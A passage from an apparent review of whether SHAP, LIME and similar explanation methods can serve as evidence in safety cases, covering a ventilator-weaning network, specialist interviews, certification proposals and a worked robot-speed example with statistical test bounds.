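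The main claim is that the network meets the safety requirement for timely predictions. These smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this argument | The whole branch |
| A neural network is a reasonable choice | Comparison of six kinds of model | Little |
| Training respects the safety requirement | Analysis of which past patients influenced a prediction | Evidence beyond one test patient, and reasons for other training choices |
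| The software is correctly built | None in this argument | The whole branch |
| The network performs well | AUC | Results from clinical use |
| The network is robust | Changes to the inputs that reverse a prediction | Evidence beyond one patient |
| Predictions rest on clinically relevant factors | Feature scores | A test of whether the scores are faithful |

The feature scores came from DeepLIFT, the SHAP-related method that McDermid and colleagues also used. The features with the highest average scores across the dataset were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration of the inhaled gas, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians and published research supported this ranking, which Jia and colleagues took as evidence that the network had learned a valid clinical association.

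That agreement shows that the scores are plausible, but there are two reasons for caution. The first is that DeepLIFT compares each patient with a reference case, which here had the lowest value of every feature in the data. If the data record gender as 0 or 1, every patient with a 0 matches the reference and gets a gender score of zero, however much the network uses gender. A low average gender score is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores gender.

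The second is that clinicians choose the ventilator's mode, and they may change it because they have already decided to remove the tube soon. A network could then predict well by recognising their preparations, and its top features would still look medically sensible, but it would be little help to a clinician who had not yet decided. Developers could investigate this by testing the network only on data recorded before clinicians began preparing.

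The evidence for robustness raises the same question. Jia and colleagues took a patient the network predicted should stay on the ventilator and searched for changes to her data that would reverse the prediction. In all three sets of changes they found, the ventilator's mode changed, a pressure setting fell from 10 to 5, and the patient passed a breathing trial that previously had no result. Doctors might take or order all of these steps when preparing to remove the breathing tube.

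Each set changed at least five features, which the researchers regarded as a sign of robustness for this patient. But these three sets do not prove that no smaller change would reverse the prediction. The researchers acknowledged that they would need to examine many more patients.

An explanation did lead to a change in the training data. The researchers trained one network with patients who had needed the tube put back within 48 hours, and another without them. For one patient on whom the two networks disagreed, they used influence functions to calculate which training cases had most harmed the first network's prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients who had needed the tube put back, so the researchers chose the network trained without such patients. SHAP and LIME could not have identified these cases, because they score features instead of training cases.

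Jia and colleagues call explanations a valuable but insufficient part of the safety case. They accept Rudin's point that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, and add that a score describes what a model does but cannot justify it, so clinicians have to judge whether that behaviour is justified. There is also no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods, and two evaluations they cite reached different conclusions about how good simple gradients are. Regulators will often need clinical trials too.

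Their argument also has a gap that Ward and Habli's outline would reveal. The argument gives general reasons for choosing DeepLIFT, such as its ability to cope with abrupt changes in a network's gradient, but includes no test of whether the scores were faithful to this particular network.

### Specialists agree about debugging, not certification

Fresz and colleagues held their 15 interviews in early 2024 with specialists from Germany, Austria and Switzerland whom they found through their own professional networks. Those who had used explanation methods said the methods had helped them find errors, check whether a model was plausible and understand the data. They also described projects that failed because the intended users could not understand the explanations, experts had no time to study them or the results were not reproducible.

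The specialists disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected explanations to have little influence, either because performance thresholds would decide certification or because the methods could never be robust and complete enough for complex systems. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, argued that certification is meant to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds defects should be part of it. They wanted explanations to serve as a small part of the evidence, alongside testing and mathematical proof.

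The two groups disagree less than they seem to, since neither would certify a system on explanations alone. If developers use SHAP to find a fault, repair it and report the tests the new model passed, they have useful evidence, because the tests support it. A report that they used SHAP and found nothing is much weaker evidence.

Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their model relies on a dangerous shortcut. If SHAP detects half of such shortcuts and never raises false alarms, finding nothing lowers the chance to 11%. If it detects only one in ten, the chance falls to 18%. Researchers have rarely measured these detection rates, so a certifier usually cannot tell how much reassurance to take from a clean result.

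According to two specialists, a more basic problem is that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. That is risky with SHAP and LIME because a developer can submit misleading scores without knowing it, and a supplier can deliberately make explanations misleading.

Fresz and colleagues ask who should be responsible for the evidence. Manufacturers can hardly guarantee that an explanation is correct, and certifiers would need considerable expertise to examine how a manufacturer produced it. One practical solution is for the certifier to recalculate some of the scores with different background data and then change the inputs directly. The certifier would need access to the running model for this, not just a report with plots.

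### Should explanations count as evidence?

McDermid and colleagues at York would include explanations in a safety case but keep people responsible for it. They point out that a model gives a feature a large weight because that helped it get accurate results in training, and people chose the training data and the measure of success. A SHAP score for blood pressure cannot replace a justification of those choices. The researchers also warn that presenting an explanation as more rigorous than it is creates unjustified trust.

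Rudin would avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, at least for high-stakes decisions. This would strengthen a safety case considerably, because an assessor could examine the model's actual rule without having to ask whether an explanation was faithful to it. Jia and colleagues agree that developers should choose such a model if it performs about as well.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's objections to post-hoc methods but argues that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. He proposes putting the reasoning into a Bayesian network, a graph of how the relevant facts affect one another's probabilities. Experts would write and approve the graph, and a language model would translate documents into its variables. Leonelli acknowledges that this translation is still an unsolved problem. Similarly, a robot's speed could follow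 a readable rule about the distance to the nearest person, but a trained network might still have to find that person.

Other critics would rely on validation instead. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argued that current methods cannot reassure anyone about an individual decision, and recommended thorough validation. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion and said regulators should focus on safety and effectiveness, with clinical trials where appropriate.

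This is the most convincing position on the main claim of a safety case, because validation measures the outcome that the claim is about. Its weakness is that validation data can contain the same shortcuts as the training data, such as patient position in the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues. Heat maps and edited images can expose such shortcuts when accuracy figures do not.

*Explainable AI* builds on this strength by proposing an explanation-based audit trail that regulators and experts could examine. Part of the proposal is to treat inconsistent feature scores as a sign that the model is uncertain. But random sampling can also make SHAP scores inconsistent, so developers would first have to measure how much the scores vary between reruns.

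Gigiu calls explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive", but also describes them as core safety evidence. The two descriptions are compatible if a strange explanation can delay approval but a reassuring one cannot make up for a failed test. For example, a hospital would investigate if a sepsis model performed well but seemed to rely on the patient's bed number. If the model missed too many cases, the hospital would reject it however sensible its SHAP scores looked.

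Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examined the similar question of whether explanations could satisfy European Union law against discrimination. They concluded that the methods are often useful but cannot be the only guarantee that a model's outcomes are fair. Létoffé and colleagues are more critical and want to replace SHAP with logic-based methods because of the counterexamples to its scores.

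### Certified explanations and trust scores

Two proposals from 2026 would have developers certify explanations or grade them. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) start from a weakness of ordinary testing. Two robot controllers could be identical except that one ignores people whenever a wet-floor sensor is on. If the floor were dry in every test, both would have the same accuracy, confidence and errors. Shakhovska and colleagues prove that no statistic calculated from those tests' inputs, correct answers and outputs can distinguish the two.

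They therefore propose a second certificate, which measures how sensitive the model is to each input and compares the result with a reference profile:

F = 1 − D(φ, φ₀)

Here φ is the model's sensitivity profile, φ₀ is the reference profile and D is the difference between them. A model that matches the reference scores 1. Certification would cover only the operating conditions in which both the system's predictions and its explanations pass.

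The certificate measures how much a model has changed from the reference model, not whether either model is correct. If the reference model slows down only for people in bright vests, a copy with the same fault still scores 1. The developer therefore needs separate evidence that the reference model is sound.

The method also needs access to the model's internals, which suppliers of closed models may refuse. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that, under their theorem's assumptions, nobody can certify such a model against hidden faults of this kind without an arrangement such as an audit by the supplier. But the theorem covers only statistics from ordinary test cases. An assessor who can choose the inputs can switch on the wet-floor sensor, run the controller and see whether it still reacts to people. This test doesn't require access to the internals, but the assessor has to think of trying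 that sensor.

SHAP would not necessarily find the fault either. If the sensor is off in both the case being explained and the background data, the sensor's exact marginal SHAP score is zero for both controllers. The theorem gives good reason to look beyond ordinary test data, but it doesn't justify trusting SHAP scores.

The researchers also report that, in a study of public discussion about climate, a monitor anticipated errors up to six years ahead. Withholding predictions when the monitor raised a warning cut errors by 28%. But the monitor used only the model's inputs, so the result is not evidence for certifying explanations.

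The second proposal gives SHAP and LIME explanations a single grade. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, define a Trust Score as the average of two measures. Robustness is high if adding slight noise to the input hardly changes the explanation. Fidelity is supposed to be high if the top features really affect the prediction. For the top k features, the formula is

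Fₖ = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k features)| / |f(x)|

leaving out a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The software removes a feature by replacing it with its average.

The formula gives higher fidelity to explanations that pick less important features, which is the opposite of what the researchers intended. Suppose a model predicts a probability of 0.8. If removing the explanation's top features lowers it to 0.2, those features matter, but the fidelity is only 0.25. If removing them changes nothing, the fidelity is a perfect 1. A program that always lists the same irrelevant features would therefore get the highest possible Trust Score.

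The error affects the published results. For a neural network that predicted malnutrition in Madagascar, removing LIME's top three features changed the output by an average of 1.6%, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16.1%. Yet LIME got a Trust Score of 0.81 and SHAP only 0.73. Reversing the fidelity measure would put SHAP slightly ahead, at 0.47 to 0.43.

The test was also small. The dataset had 253 records with 83 features each, and only three records in one of the four classes. The researchers audited 30 cases. They acknowledge that random noise may not resemble a real change such as a drought, and that users have to choose how to weight each measure. Even with a corrected formula, an average could hide a serious weakness. An explanation with a robustness of 1 and a fidelity of 0.4 would average 0.7, the same as one that scored 0.7 on both.

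### Testing one claim about a robot

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim in its safety case that "the robot slows because a person is near". In one recorded event, the robot's learned controller chose a speed of 0.5 metres per second when a person was two metres away. The average speed for the background cases was 1.2 metres per second. SHAP attributes −0.5 of the −0.7 difference to the person, −0.15 to a narrow aisle and −0.05 to a heavy load.

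The claim could mean that the robot would have gone faster in this event if nobody had been there, or that it slows whenever somebody is near. Safety depends on the general claim, which the scores for one event cannot establish. They don't establish the narrower claim either, because the −0.5 is an average over many artificial situations.

Before an assessor can interpret the scores, the manufacturer has to declare:

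- the exact version of the model, and which output the scores explain
- what each feature means, such as whether "person" is a distance reading or a patch of a camera image
- for SHAP, the background data, value function, estimator and number of samples
- for LIME, the number of altered copies, the neighbourhood width and how well the surrogate fits
- how the manufacturer chose the events to explain

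The last item matters because a manufacturer could calculate scores for 1,000 events and submit the ten that look best. The manufacturer can then carry out these checks:

| Check | What to do | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Recalculate with several backgrounds that include moments with nobody near | The person's score falls to about zero or changes sign |
| Repeated runs | Recalculate with new random samples | Another feature often ranks first |
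| Fit | Compare LIME's surrogate with the controller at several widths | The surrogate gives a very different speed, or the person's coefficient changes sign |
| Removing the person | Run the controller on the same scene without the person | The robot stays slow |
| Adding a person | Put people into scenes where the robot was moving fast | The robot does not slow |
| Changing something else | Keep the person but change the clothing, lighting or aisle | The robot speeds up |

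The checks on background, repeated runs and fit test the explanation, while the changes to the scene test the controller itself. If the controller behaves correctly in many varied scenes, the general claim has good support even if the SHAP scores were wrong. The claim does not hold if the controller fails in those scenes, however stable and plausible the scores are.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends looking for "argument defeaters", which are reasons why an argument might fail. Several could defeat this one:

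- The controller reacts to bright vests. Perhaps it slows in 198 of 200 scenes in which people wear vests, but in only 130 of 200 when they do not. If one image patch contains both the person and the vest, SHAP gives the patch a high score in either case.
- The controller has learned which aisles people usually use, and does not react when somebody appears elsewhere.
- A separate safety monitor slowed the robot, and the controller would have kept going.
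- The robot reacts to people, but too late to avoid hitting them.
- The software on the robot differs from the version that the manufacturer explained.

A robot may be safe even if the claim is false. For example, a robot that slows for every obstacle would stay slow if the person left but their trolley remained, so the person was not the only reason it slowed. A robot that reacts too late is dangerous even if the claim is true. The manufacturer would do better to claim instead that "the robot slows to at most 0.5 metres per second whenever a person is within two metres". This is the behaviour that safety requires, and an engineer can test it without an explanation.

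### What 3,000 trials can establish

Suppose the manufacturer tests the new claim in 3,000 trials and the robot slows correctly every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.001. The manufacturer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the robot fails in at most about 0.1% of encounters.

A SHAP score gives no such bound, however large or stable it is, because it does not measure how often the system fails. Explaining all 3,000 successful trials would not tighten the bound either.

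The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. Neither 3,000 frames from one video nor 300 walks by each of ten employees meet this condition. One specialist interviewed by Fresz and colleagues also pointed out that conventional testing often uses one input to represent a group of similar ones. With a learned model, it is hard to know which inputs belong in the same group.

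Even a valid result may not be enough. If the robot meets people 20 times an hour, a failure rate of 0.1% per encounter allows one failure every 50 hours. That rate is about 180,000 times the limit for emergency braking in the earlier example, so the manufacturer would still need an independent safety monitor or much stronger evidence.

An overall figure can also hide poor performance in a rare but dangerous situation. If people are kneeling in 1% of encounters, 3,000 representative trials include only about 30 of them. Even if the robot slows in all 30, this shows only that it fails to slow for at most about 10% of kneeling people, at the same level of confidence.

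SHAP and LIME can suggest where to test more. If LIME's heat maps mostly highlight the heads and shoulders of standing people, a developer might suspect that the robot misses people who are kneeling. Another 3,000 trials with kneeling people could lower the bound for them to 0.1% as well. The developer should report these trials separately, because a deliberately difficult set of tests does not give the failure rate in ordinary use. Paterson and colleagues expect verification data to contain more difficult cases than real life does, so the same caution applies to AMLAS.

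If the robot fails in 150 of those trials, the developer can retrain the model and test it with new scenes. The safety case could then record that the developer first suspected the weakness from LIME's output, that the original model failed in 5% of trials, and that the retrained model had no failures in 3,000 new trials with kneeling people. An assessor could accept the improvement without deciding whether the original heat maps were faithful.
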